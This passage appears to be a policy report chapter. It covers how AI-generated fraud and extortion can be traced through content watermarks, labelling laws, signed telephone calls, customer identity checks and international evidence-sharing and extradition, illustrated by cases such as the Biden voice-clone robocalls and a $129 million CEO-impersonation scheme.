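Investigators can only follow records that someone has kept, and lawmakers have begun to require companies to create such records before any crime takes place. Provenance rules require AI companies to mark their systems' output, and identity rules require companies to check who their customers are. The table shows which records police can use to find a customer, and which can only be used to warn a victim or identify a company.

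| Requirement | Is the content synthetic? | Which service? | Which customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Yes, if the generator adds it | Yes | Rarely |
| Watermark | Yes | Usually | Not normally |
| Visible label | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Signed telephone call | No | The telephone company | Only through the company's records |
| SIM card registration | No | The mobile network | The registered holder |
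| Advertiser check | No | The advertising platform | The registered advertiser |
| Payment account check | No | The bank or payment firm | The registered holder |
| AI account check | No | The AI company | The registered holder |

Most labelling laws require only a label that identifies content as synthetic. In the scammer's profit formula, *pF − c − qS*, a label can lower *p*, the share of people who pay, but it does not change *q*, the risk of a penalty. Conversations cost so little that a scam like Squire's could still be profitable even if a label put off nine in ten victims.

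### Marks on pictures, audio and text

Content Credentials are signed records attached to a media file. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. When an image generator makes a picture, it writes a short record of the tool, the time and any edits. It also computes a hash of the picture, a string of characters that changes if even one pixel does, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate. The certificate normally belongs to the company that runs the generator, so the check identifies that company but not the person who used the generator.

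The provenance record is stored alongside the image, so ordinary copying or conversion can lose it. A watermark is harder to lose because the generator builds it into the content. Google's SynthID, for example, alters an image's pixels in a pattern that people cannot see but Google's detector can recognise.

In text, the mark lies in the choice of words. In one simple scheme, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves afresh before each word, and the model leans towards words in the favoured half. Ordinary text takes about half its words from the favoured halves. If *k* of a text's *n* words are favoured, the detector calculates how far that count is from chance:

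*z = (k − n/2) / √(n/4)*

If 140 of a text's 200 words are favoured, *z* is 5.7, and chance would produce a count that high in fewer than one text in ten million. If 14 of 20 words are favoured, the proportion is the same, but *z* is only 1.8, and about one ordinary text in 17 would score as high. Many scam messages are that short. SynthID's text watermark uses a more elaborate scheme but also works better on longer passages.

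A company could give each customer a different watermark, which would link a picture directly to an account. None of the labelling laws in the European Union, California, China or India requires this.

People can read visible labels, such as an "AI-generated" caption, without software, but the labels may lead them to trust whatever has no label. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's labelling law, warned of this in a statement printed in *SB 1000* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to amend that law. Suppose a woman receives a video that is equally likely to be real or fake. If 60 percent of fakes carry a label and real videos never do, an unlabelled video has a 29 percent chance of being fake. If fraudsters avoid labels, so that only 10 percent of the fakes she might receive have one, the chance is 47 percent, and the missing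 label should hardly reassure her.

Becker also acknowledged that some marks do not survive deliberate tampering, or even ordinary file compression, and that people can forge them. A forged mark could make a genuine recording look synthetic, which would help a defendant discredit it.

### What the labelling laws require

| Law | Who must comply | Applies from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Companies that provide AI systems, and people who use them professionally | 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
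| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of generative AI systems; later also large platforms, hosting sites and camera makers | 2 August 2026, with further duties in 2027 and 2028 | $5,000 per violation per day |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms, app stores and users | 1 September 2025 | Set by other laws |
| India's synthetic media rules | AI services and platforms | 20 February 2026 | Possible loss of legal protection for what users post |

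The European Union postponed part of Article 50 shortly before it took effect. An amending regulation gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). New systems had to comply from August. The same regulation banned two practices from 2 December, involving AI-made intimate images of people without their consent and child sexual abuse material. Fines for these can reach €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. The bans could make tools for deepfake extortion harder to obtain, but they do not help the police identify extortionists.

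Under Article 50, providers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. The marks need not show much more than that the content is synthetic. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that providers do not have to keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed.

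Providers must also design chatbots to tell people they are talking to AI. The rule applies only when the system deals with a person directly, so nobody has to tell a victim that AI wrote the messages if a scammer copies a chatbot's replies into WhatsApp himself.

Taken literally, the rules also apply to fraudsters. Anyone who uses AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes, and under the guidelines, any activity that regularly earns a person money is professional. Someone who makes a living from deepfake investment videos would therefore have to label them or face a fine. People who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons do not have to label them, but the company whose software they use must still mark the files.

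The European Commission goes further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating. It expects providers to design agents that disclose whom they are acting for. This is the only part of the European rules aimed at identifying the customer, which is what the police need. But a fraudster can give his agent a false name, so the disclosure is of little use unless the provider has checked it.

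The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the law. It generally requires several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), so one mark may survive if another is lost. By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one part, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to the European Commission's list (2026). The list did not include xAI, DeepSeek or the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the law.

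California requires hidden marks in images, video and audio to include the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The requirement does not cover text. Police could use the time and identifier to ask the company which account made a particular picture. The company could answer only if it had kept a log linking identifiers to accounts, which the marking rules do not require.

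The public cannot identify the customer from the marks. Companies must offer a free tool for reading them, but SB 1000, an amendment enacted on 30 September 2026, generally forbids the tool to display personal information unless the person concerned agrees, which an extortionist is unlikely to do. Before the amendment passed, Senator Josh Becker's office predicted in a press release, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), that consumers would often be able to learn who had created something.

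SB 1000 also removed the exemption for systems with fewer than a million monthly users, so the law now covers any generative system that the public can use in California. If a company learns that an identifiable licensee has altered the company's system so that it no longer complies, the company has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, who then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But companies do not have to look for such changes, and a fraudster running an altered copy on his own computer is unlikely to be an identifiable licensee.

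Open models present the same difficulty in Europe. The European Commission applies Article 50 to free and open-source AI systems, but not to a model released on its own. Whoever builds a system from the model must mark its output, and a criminal who builds one will probably leave the marks out. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), as amended, will put some pressure on distributors instead. From January 2027, it will bar websites from knowingly offering for download a generative system that omits the required marks.

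China's measures require a visible label and a hidden one, which contains the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. A user can ask for content without the visible label, but the provider must then log who received it and keep the log for at least six months. Separate rules, in force since January 2023, require services that synthesise voices, faces or text to verify their users' real identities. Chinese police may therefore be able to trace a labelled file to a named customer, if the offender used a Chinese service under their own name.

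India's rules require services that create synthetic media to label it and, where feasible, embed lasting metadata that identifies the service. Large social networks must ask users to declare synthetic uploads and check those declarations. Services that create synthetic media must also warn users that if they misuse the service, their identity may be disclosed to the victim where the law allows it. This warning is closer to a deterrent than a label is, because it addresses the offender.

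### Whether viewers see the marks

Many websites discard metadata when they process an upload, and those that read it do not always show it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with Content Credentials attached, to eight large platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to open. In the same year the publication Indicator put 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube and found labels on about 30 percent. Both tests came before the European and Californian laws applied, so the platforms may do better now.

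A missing provenance mark makes a picture harder for investigators to trace, as well as harder for viewers to judge. If an extortionist sends a picture through an app that discards metadata, the victim's copy may contain nothing to show which company's tool made it.

The EU does not require platforms that only pass on other people's content to keep the marks, although the European Commission strongly encourages them to. From 1 January 2027, California will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for standard provenance data, show users what they find and not knowingly remove it. The rule covers social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and messaging services that can reach more than 100 people at once. It does not cover telecommunications services, so it does not apply to an ordinary telephone call in which a fraudster uses a clone of a grandson's voice.

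From 2028, new cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in California must by default add hidden marks to what they record, where technically feasible. These marks could help prosecutors more than marks on fakes do. If a victim recorded a scammer's video call on a second phone, the file would show which device made it and when, making it easier to get the recording admitted in court.

### Signed telephone calls

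American telephone companies sign calls much as an image generator signs a picture, using a system called STIR/SHAKEN that the largest carriers had to adopt by June 2021. The caller's company attaches a signed statement giving the calling number, the number called, the time and a grade. Grade A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. Grade B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right. Grade C means it knows only where the call entered its network, as is common with calls from abroad. The receiving company checks the signature and can flag or block the call. The signature is lost if the call crosses an older network that cannot carry it.

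The signature identifies the company that vouched for the call. This speeds up a traceback, in which investigators search from carrier to carrier for the call's origin. An industry group sends each carrier a request, and American rules require an answer within 24 hours. The search may end with a customer's name, or with a foreign company that does not reply. Neither the signature nor the traceback shows whether the voice is synthetic.

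In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call from a clone of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. The security firm Pindrop concluded that the recording was made with ElevenLabs' software. Investigators traced the calls to Lingo Telecom, which had given them grade A, vouching for the caller's right to use the number, although the caller had no such right. The public learned who was responsible only after a magician told reporters that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid him to make the recording, and Kramer admitted he was behind the calls.

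The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. But in June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges, although investigators had established that the voice was synthetic, which service had made it and who had ordered it.

It is hard to tell whether signed calls have reduced fraud. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell from about 5 million in the 2021 fiscal year to about 2 million in 2024, but over the same period reported losses to frauds that began with a phone call rose from about $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion a year. The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received about 50 billion automated calls in 2021 and 53 billion in 2024, though many were legal. People may be complaining less because their phones now silence suspicious calls. Signing probably makes it harder for scammers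 to display a false number, but they can still rent real ones.

### Identity checks on customers

More than 150 countries require people to register prepaid SIM cards. In the Delhi blackmail case, the phone number behind the suspect's WhatsApp account was a promising lead largely because Indian networks must verify their customers' identities.

There is little evidence that SIM card registration reduces crime overall. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, reported in 2016 that it knew of no empirical proof that it does. Its members pay for the checks, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Mexico introduced registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an assessment found that it had not helped to prevent or prosecute the crimes it targeted. But countries tend to adopt registration when crime is already rising, so comparing crime before and after could miss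 a real benefit.

Poor checks are one reason for the disappointing results. The Philippines made SIM registration compulsory in 2022, and the next year investigators told the Senate they had registered a SIM using a picture of a monkey. AI also makes good checks harder. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an FBI warning from December 2024 that generative AI makes it much easier to counterfeit identity documents.

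Checks on advertisers have a more encouraging record. In 2024, Taiwan passed a law that made platforms verify who was behind their advertisements. According to internal Meta documents that Reuters described in December 2025, scam advertisements there then fell sharply, but some of the blocked advertisements went to users in other countries instead. This displacement suggests that the advertisers were avoiding the check and had not given up fraud for fear of arrest.

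Banks have long had to identify their customers, and fraudsters have responded by recruiting money mules and stealing identities. Fraudsters would probably do the same if AI companies checked every customer. Since 2025, OpenAI has required some business customers to show government identification before using certain advanced models through its API. The requirement should deter careless offenders, but others will borrow an account or turn to an open model.

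California may have made such checks harder. According to Morrison Foerster, SB 1000 bars companies from making access to a generative system depend on personal information beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. The rule protects ordinary users' privacy, but a broad reading would also stop companies from asking for identification to deter fraud, because the Act does not require them to know who their customers are. Courts could read it more narrowly.

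The invented enforcement chain used earlier gives a sense of how much identity checks would have to achieve. Suppose that checks produced a name in every reported case, but that only one name in five belonged to the fraudster and the rest belonged to mules and victims of identity theft. With the other steps unchanged, the chance of conviction would be

*0.14 × 0.20 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.59 percent*

That is four times the original figure, but still below the 1 percent break-even point calculated earlier for a $500 fraud. The police would also have four wrong names for every correct one.

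### Anonymity, surveillance and exclusion

Supporters of traceable identity usually want a company to hold each user's real name and release it when a court orders it to. Users could still go by any name in public, much as drivers are anonymous to each other but not to the police, who can look up their number plates. If offenders knew that every account led to a person, their perceived risk might rise well before arrests did.

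The main objection is that the same record exposes people who have good reasons to hide. A woman who has left a violent husband, a journalist's source and a critic of a government all depend on accounts that nobody can connect to them. In 2015 David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, recommended that states not require people to register SIM cards or to identify themselves to use online services.

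The European Court of Human Rights took a different view in 2020, when it ruled in *Breyer v. Germany* that Germany could require registration of prepaid SIM cards. It considered the intrusion limited and noted the safeguards on access to the data. That reasoning is fairly convincing for Germany, but it depends on independent courts and regulators. In a country where the police can demand the name behind a critical post, registration does the damage that Kaye feared and may not catch many fraudsters.

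From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments, in an attempt to improve behaviour online. Its communications regulator found that malicious comments fell only from 13.9 to 13 percent of the total in the first year. In 2011 intruders stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular South Korean sites, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the requirement down. The small fall in malicious comments is weak evidence about fraud, since few people expect to be arrested for a comment, but it suggests that recording people's identities deters little if offenders do not expect anyone to check the records.

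Criminals can also use stolen identity data to commit the fraud that identity checks are supposed to prevent. In October 2025 the messaging company Discord disclosed that an intrusion at a contractor might have exposed pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents. A fraudster could use such pictures to open accounts in other people's names. Companies can reduce this risk by deleting documents after checking them, but if they also delete the name, they can't tell the police who the user was.

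Identity checks also shut people out. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and others have documents that a foreign company's software will not accept. A partial remedy is to require identification only for the services that large-scale fraud needs most, such as advertising, bulk calling or cloning another person's voice. This would let people ask a chatbot for help with a letter anonymously, but it might also let an extortionist who needs only one photograph and one image generator remain anonymous.

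In 2024 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities proposed a way to limit abuse without collecting names. A trusted body would give each person one "personhood credential". Holders could prove to a website that they had a credential without revealing who they were, and each site would see a different pseudonym that stayed the same on every visit. A ban from an AI service would then be a heavier penalty, because a fraudster could not return with just a new email address, as the reseller that Anthropic banned did within days. But the police would still have no name, and fraudsters who already pay people for the use of their bank accounts could also pay them for their credentials.

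## Obtaining evidence and suspects from other countries

An identity check may record a fraudster's name in a company's files, but if the files or the fraudster are in another country, police need that country's help to obtain the files or arrest the fraudster. They often need such help because the victim, server, bank account and offender can each be in a different country.

One example is a case that reached a Californian court in October 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Extradited for Alleged Role in Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam* (2026), people working for Cambodian scam centres befriended Americans online and persuaded them to invest through fake cryptocurrency sites. More than $36.9 million went from American bank accounts to one account at Deltec Bank in the Bahamas. The bank converted the money into Tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to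 the dollar, and sent it to a wallet controlled in Cambodia. Prosecutors accuse Zheng Zhao, a Chinese national extradited from the Netherlands, of helping to arrange this.

| Country | Connection to the alleged fraud | What its authorities could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Victims, shell companies, first bank accounts | Interview victims, obtain American bank records, bring charges |
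| Bahamas | The Deltec account | Order the bank to produce records, freeze any money left |
| Cambodia | Scam centres and the wallet | Search buildings, seize phones, arrest the people inside |
| Netherlands | The suspect | Arrest him and hand him over |

American investigators identified 174 victims, but they had no power to inspect a Bahamian bank's records or search a building in Cambodia. The Cambodian police could search the building, but the victims lived on another continent and had little reason to report the fraud to them. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* cites such territorial limits as a reason so little cybercrime ends in a court decision.

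### Mutual legal assistance

The traditional way to get evidence from abroad is mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another to collect it. Suppose a detective in Leeds wants to read the messages in a suspect's Gmail account. A British prosecutor drafts a request, and a central office in London sends it to the US Department of Justice. An American prosecutor takes it to a judge, who must find probable cause to believe the account contains evidence of a crime. Google then hands over the messages, which return by the same route. If the request does not meet the American standard, it goes back to Britain for more detail.

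In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that the United States took about 10 months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence. A Council of Europe committee found in 2014 that countries typically took 6 to 24 months to reply to each other. Delays may have changed since then. Some governments still send requests on paper, but a new European protocol (UK government, 2026) allows states to accept them electronically.

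Delays add up when investigators need the answer to one request to know where to send the next. If stolen money passed through banks in three foreign countries and each request takes 10 months, the last bank's records arrive after two and a half years. If each bank answered in 10 days, the same search would take a month. Requests can also fail, and if each had a 70 percent chance of success, investigators would get the last bank's records in only 34 percent of cases. A company that deletes login records after six months would no longer have those from the time of the fraud when investigators sent the second request.

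Police also share information informally, which is faster, although courts may not accept it as evidence. Peters and Jordan describe a gang that had attacked more than 100 financial institutions in over 40 countries since 2013. Spanish police arrested its suspected leader in 2018 with help from the FBI, Europol, security companies, and police in Romania, Moldova, Belarus and Taiwan. Few investigations of ordinary fraud could get this much help.

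### Faster routes to evidence

Governments have created several alternatives. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Route | Who receives the request | Time allowed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | A foreign government | No fixed deadline for handing over evidence | In force, 82 parties |
| Second Additional Protocol | Mainly the foreign company | About 30 days for customer details | Four known ratifications of the five needed |
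| CLOUD Act agreements | The foreign company | Set by each order | In force between the US and Britain, and the US and Australia |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | The company's representative in the EU | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | In effect since 18 August 2026 |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | A foreign government | No fixed deadline for handing over evidence | 96 signatures, 3 of the 40 ratifications needed |

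The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty from 2001, is the main international agreement on cybercrime. Papua New Guinea became its 82nd party in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). Members must make hacking and computer fraud crimes and run a contact point that is open 24 hours a day. If investigators ask a member to preserve data, it must have the data kept for at least 60 days, which gives the investigators time to make a formal request. This prevents a company from deleting the records, but investigators must still wait for mutual legal assistance before they can read them.

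The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention would let investigators ask a foreign company directly for a customer's name, address and similar details. If the company did not answer within 30 days, they could turn to its government, which should serve an order within 45 days and give the company 20 days to comply. Even with this second step, the process would take about three months. But the protocol needs five ratifications to take effect (Global Security Mag, 2022). Serbia and Japan ratified it in 2023, Hungary ratified it in February 2026 (Council of Europe, *CyberSPEX*, 2026), and Costa Rica became the fourth country to do so (CADE, *Costa Rica ratifies Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*).

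American law generally forbids companies such as Google to give the contents of messages to a foreign government, which is why the detective in Leeds needed an American judge. The CLOUD Act, an American law from 2018, allows the United States to lift that ban for countries with which it has an agreement. Its agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. British authorities can now send an order straight to the company in a serious case, as long as they do not target Americans or people in the United States. In the first two years they sent more than 20,000 orders, nearly all for live interception, according to a US Department of Justice report to Congress. American authorities sent 63 to British companies.

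The EU's e-Evidence Regulation took effect on 18 August 2026, as the Cyprus News Agency's *Σε ισχύ ο κανονισμός ΕΕ για ηλεκτρονικά αποδεικτικά στοιχεία σε ποινικές έρευνες* (2026) reported. It lets a prosecutor in one member state order a company that offers services in the EU to produce data, wherever the company stores it. A company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover. A prosecutor who orders the contents of messages must usually notify the authorities in the country where the company has its representative, and those authorities can object. Denmark does not take part in the regulation.

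These faster routes apply mainly to communications companies. The e-Evidence Regulation excludes financial services, so a French investigator who needs records from a Latvian bank must use an older EU procedure that allows up to 120 days. This is a serious gap in fraud cases, where the payment trail is often the best lead. The Regulation may also not cover every chatbot company, because it was written for services that let people communicate with each other or store data.

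### The UN convention and its critics

Many important countries, including China, Russia, India and Cambodia, do not belong to the Budapest Convention. All four have signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The UN convention covers hacking and online fraud and provides a basis for sharing electronic evidence and extraditing suspects.

By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime, but only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it, according to Propp (2026) in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so it could not apply before March 2027 even if 37 more countries ratified at once. The United States has not signed. Israel and the United Arab Emirates are not among the signatories listed in *United Nations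 Convention against Cybercrime*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank.

Countries can also limit their commitments under the convention. Qatar refuses to be bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, which makes the convention less useful against sexual extortion there. Vietnam will use the convention as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same.

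The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch, Privacy International and the technology company Cisco all opposed the convention, according to TechRadar's *New UN cybercrime treaty asks countries to share data and extradite suspects*. They argued that it forces states to establish broad electronic surveillance without adequately protecting basic rights. A particular concern is that countries must help each other collect electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries, such crimes include criticising the ruler or having a same-sex relationship. Peters and Jordan note that some governments have regularly used their campaigns against cybercrime to target journalists and opposition figures.

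Defenders reply that the convention allows states to refuse a request they believe is politically motivated, and that its text prohibits using it to suppress human rights. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* explains that the convention does not require states to store everyone's internet traffic, only to be able to help with individual requests. The Budapest Convention also requires its members to be able to intercept traffic.

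The right to refuse protects a dissident only if the country that receives the request wants to refuse it. Germany might well turn down a request for a Russian journalist's emails, but two authoritarian governments may willingly help each other. They can already do so without a treaty, although the convention would give their cooperation a respectable legal form. But if countries refused to cooperate with any government that abuses its powers, investigators would get no help in several countries where large frauds originate.

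The dispute may grow, because UN members will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a supplementary protocol. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Chinese proposal to make it a crime to spread false information intentionally with AI. Russia wants to add offences covering extremism, historical content and the criminal use of AI. The European Union and Britain want evidence of a gap before anyone adds offences. Such a gap is hard to see for AI-enabled fraud, because the convention's definition of fraud does not depend on the technology used. Cloning a voice to trick someone out of money is fraud under that definition, just as imitating the voice would be.

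### Extradition and its limits

Even when evidence identifies an offender, a country usually needs him in custody to punish him. In extradition, one country asks another to arrest a suspect and hand him over. A court in the second country checks that the request complies with the treaty and with that country's own laws. The suspect can appeal, and in many countries a minister makes the final decision.

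The time it takes to obtain a suspect from another country varies widely. Spanish police arrested Joseph O'Connor, a British man who took part in the 2020 hijacking of celebrities' Twitter accounts, in July 2021. He reached New York 21 months later, pleaded guilty within weeks and received five years in prison. Within the EU, a simplified warrant makes the process much faster. French police arrested the Finnish hacker Julius Kivimäki in February 2023, and he was back in Finland about three weeks later. In 2024, a Finnish court sentenced him to more than six years in prison for hacking a psychotherapy company and blackmailing its patients.

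Finding a suspect can take longer than extraditing him. The FBI began investigating two websites that sold phishing kits and stolen credentials in September 2020, according to SC Media's *Algerian man extradited from Spain, charged with running cybercrime operation* (2026). The alleged operator arrived from Spain only in 2026, even though he had left personal information in early versions of his code.

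Most extradition treaties require the act to be a crime in both countries, usually with a maximum sentence of at least a year. This rule protected the Filipino student suspected of releasing the ILOVEYOU computer worm in 2000, because the Philippines had no law against it at the time. Fraud and extortion rarely cause this problem, since nearly every country punishes them. A threat to publish a fabricated nude might cause it if the offender demands nothing in return, because many countries have no equivalent of the American TAKE IT DOWN Act. Courts normally compare the conduct rather than the names of the offences, so prosecutors can often meet the requirement by charging an AI-enabled scam as ordinary fraud.

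Many countries, including China, Russia and Brazil, do not extradite their own citizens. Under the Budapest Convention, a member that refuses for this reason must, if asked, put the case before its own prosecutors. A trial at home can make punishment just as certain. But the evidence and witnesses then have to come from the country that sought extradition, and local prosecutors may care less about victims abroad. In 2018 English judges refused to extradite Lauri Love, whom the United States accused of hacking government computers, mainly because of his health. They urged British prosecutors to pursue the case at home, but a year later he still faced no charges.

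A suspect whose own country will not extradite him may still travel to one that will. Prosecutors can keep an indictment secret so that he does not know he is wanted. They can also ask Interpol, the international police organisation, to issue a Red Notice, which is a request to police in other countries to find and provisionally arrest someone. Each country decides whether to act on it. Secrecy makes an arrest more likely, but an indictment cannot deter other people while it is secret.

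Even an arrest and a guilty plea may not ensure punishment. In April 2024 American agents at Atlanta's airport arrested Daren Li, who had laundered money for scammers in Cambodia. Li pleaded guilty, then cut off his ankle monitor in December 2025 and disappeared. A judge sentenced him in his absence to 20 years in prison.

### The $129 million case

In October 2024, someone posing as the chief executive of a New York investment firm messaged an employee about a confidential deal and referred the employee to someone posing as a lawyer at a well-known firm. The employee approved a transfer of $2.85 million, but the company's operations department stopped it at the last moment, according to Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*.

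American prosecutors attribute the attempt to a network that took more than $129 million from other companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit on 5 November. The department uses "super intelligence" for what reporters call AI. The men and their associates allegedly used it to imitate executives' voices, and sometimes their faces, on calls with employees who could make large payments. The Associated Press' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that they targeted thousands of companies.

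Prosecutors say that Soall mainly posed as British lawyers and that Hazan and Sheetrit laundered the money. According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), the money went to accounts in nine countries, including Spain, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and China, before the group converted it into cryptocurrency.

The table shows how far the case had moved through the enforcement chain by the day of the announcement. The starting point is July 2024, when the scheme began, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026).

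| Step | What had happened | Time since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Prosecutors had listed six companies' losses | Not public |
| Identification | Prosecutors had named three men | Not public |
| Arrest | Spain, 17 June and 5 August 2026; Britain, 7 September 2026 | 23 to 26 months |
| Prosecution | A court had unsealed the indictment; extradition was pending | 28 months |
| Conviction and sentence | Neither | |

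The first arrest came about four months after the alleged scheme ended in February 2026. If Soall's extradition takes as long as O'Connor's did, he will reach New York in March 2028. The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* describes him as a Spanish-British national, so a Spanish court may have to consider his citizenship.

Police arrested the other two suspects outside their own countries. Hazan is Israeli, and Sheetrit is an Israeli-Emirati national who lives in the Emirates. Israel extradites its citizens under certain conditions, but the Emirati constitution forbids extraditing Emirati citizens. If Sheetrit had stayed in the Emirates, bringing him to an American court might have been much harder.

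The charges are wire fraud, identity theft and money laundering, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the men used AI. Some of the evidence mentioned so far has little to do with technology. Soall allegedly kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Hazan allegedly boasted of having laundered money since 1994, including more than $400 million in the past three years. A money launderer has good reason to exaggerate his experience to customers, so the boast is weak evidence of the amounts.

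No court has tested the evidence against the three men. Prosecutors listed six losses, which add up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. The Justice Department did not say in its announcement whether anyone has recovered any of the money. Other members of the network may still be free.

Each man faces up to 104 years in prison, according to *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026). The sums involved suggest why the threat of prison might not have deterred them. If a member of such a network expected to make $10 million and regarded prison as equivalent to losing $20 million, Becker's model implies that the chance of punishment would have to exceed 50 percent to deter him. Hazan was also convicted in New York in 2008 of conspiracy to commit bank fraud. If the new charges are true, his earlier punishment did not stop him from returning to crime.

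### Extortion suspects from Nigeria

Several American cases of sexual extortion have progressed further than the $129 million case, although the sums were small. In March 2022 Jordan DeMay, a 17-year-old in Michigan, killed himself after someone posing as a girl on Instagram obtained an intimate picture of him and demanded money. Investigators traced the account to Nigeria, where authorities arrested two brothers from Lagos, Samuel and Samson Ogoshi. Nigeria extradited them in August 2023, 17 months after DeMay's death. Both pleaded guilty, and in September 2024 a judge sentenced each to 17 and a half years in prison. A third man charged in the case was still fighting extradition.

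Nigeria also extradited Hassanbunhussein Lawal in January 2025. South Carolina prosecutors accuse him of extorting another 17-year-old, Gavin Guffey, who died in July 2022, two and a half years before the extradition.

Unlike the Emirates, Nigeria extradited its own citizens, so investigators did not have to wait for the suspects to travel. The brothers also had fewer ways to delay the case than a professional money launderer may have. But these cases are weak evidence about the risk in a typical extortion, because each involved a death that drew unusual attention from the police and the public. The FBI received 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025, and extraditions for sexual extortion are still rare enough that each one makes the news.

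The Nigerian cases involved real pictures, not deepfakes, but investigators can trace accounts and payments the same way when the picture is fabricated, as in the Delhi blackmail case.

### What arrest operations measure

International police organisations often announce arrests in large batches. Interpol coordinates national police forces but cannot make arrests itself, and neither can Europol, the EU's police agency.

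| Operation | Arrests | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Interpol, cybercrime in Africa, June to August 2025 | 1,209 | $97.4 million recovered |
| Interpol, cybercrime in Africa, 2026 | 1,462 | More than $105 million recovered |
| International action against cryptocurrency scams, April 2026 | More than 270 | |
| Europol, investment fraud run from Spain, June 2025 | 5 | €460 million allegedly laundered |
| Europol, SIM card network in Latvia, October 2025 | 5 | About €4.9 million in victims' losses |

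Anjum and Abdalla cite Interpol's 2026 figures, and FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crypto scam networks targeting Americans dismantled in global sting, 270+ arrested* describes the April operation. During another Interpol operation in 2025, police in 40 countries and territories recovered $439 million. Recovered money helps victims and lowers the offender's profit, even if nobody goes to prison. In October 2026, eight countries and the EU signed a treaty meant to make it easier to confiscate criminals' assets, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

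The number of arrests is a poor measure of how many frauds a case involves. The five people arrested in Spain belonged to a network with more than 5,000 victims, so if all five go to prison, thousands of frauds will have led to a penalty. A raid that catches 500 beginners might account for fewer frauds.

Police usually announce arrests long before any trial, and they seldom publish the later outcomes together. The known outcomes differ widely. In November 2022 London police arrested Tejay Fletcher, who ran iSpoof, a website that let fraudsters display false telephone numbers. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to more than 13 years in prison six months after his arrest. The case took only six months partly because he lived in the country that prosecuted him. The operation led to 142 arrests, but the site had about 59,000 registered users. In December 2024 Nigerian authorities arrested 792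 people in a raid on a suspected scam centre in Lagos. By August 2025 they had deported 102 foreigners convicted after the raid, and they may have deported more since.

Interpol's arrest count is not enough to calculate the chance of punishment. One would also need to know how many of those arrested are convicted, how many offences they committed, and how many offences took place in total. If courts convicted 40 percent of the 1,462 people arrested in Africa, and each had committed 50 frauds, about 29,000 frauds would have led to a conviction. The chance of punishment would be 0.29 percent if there were 10 million frauds in the same period, and 0.03 percent if there were 100 million.

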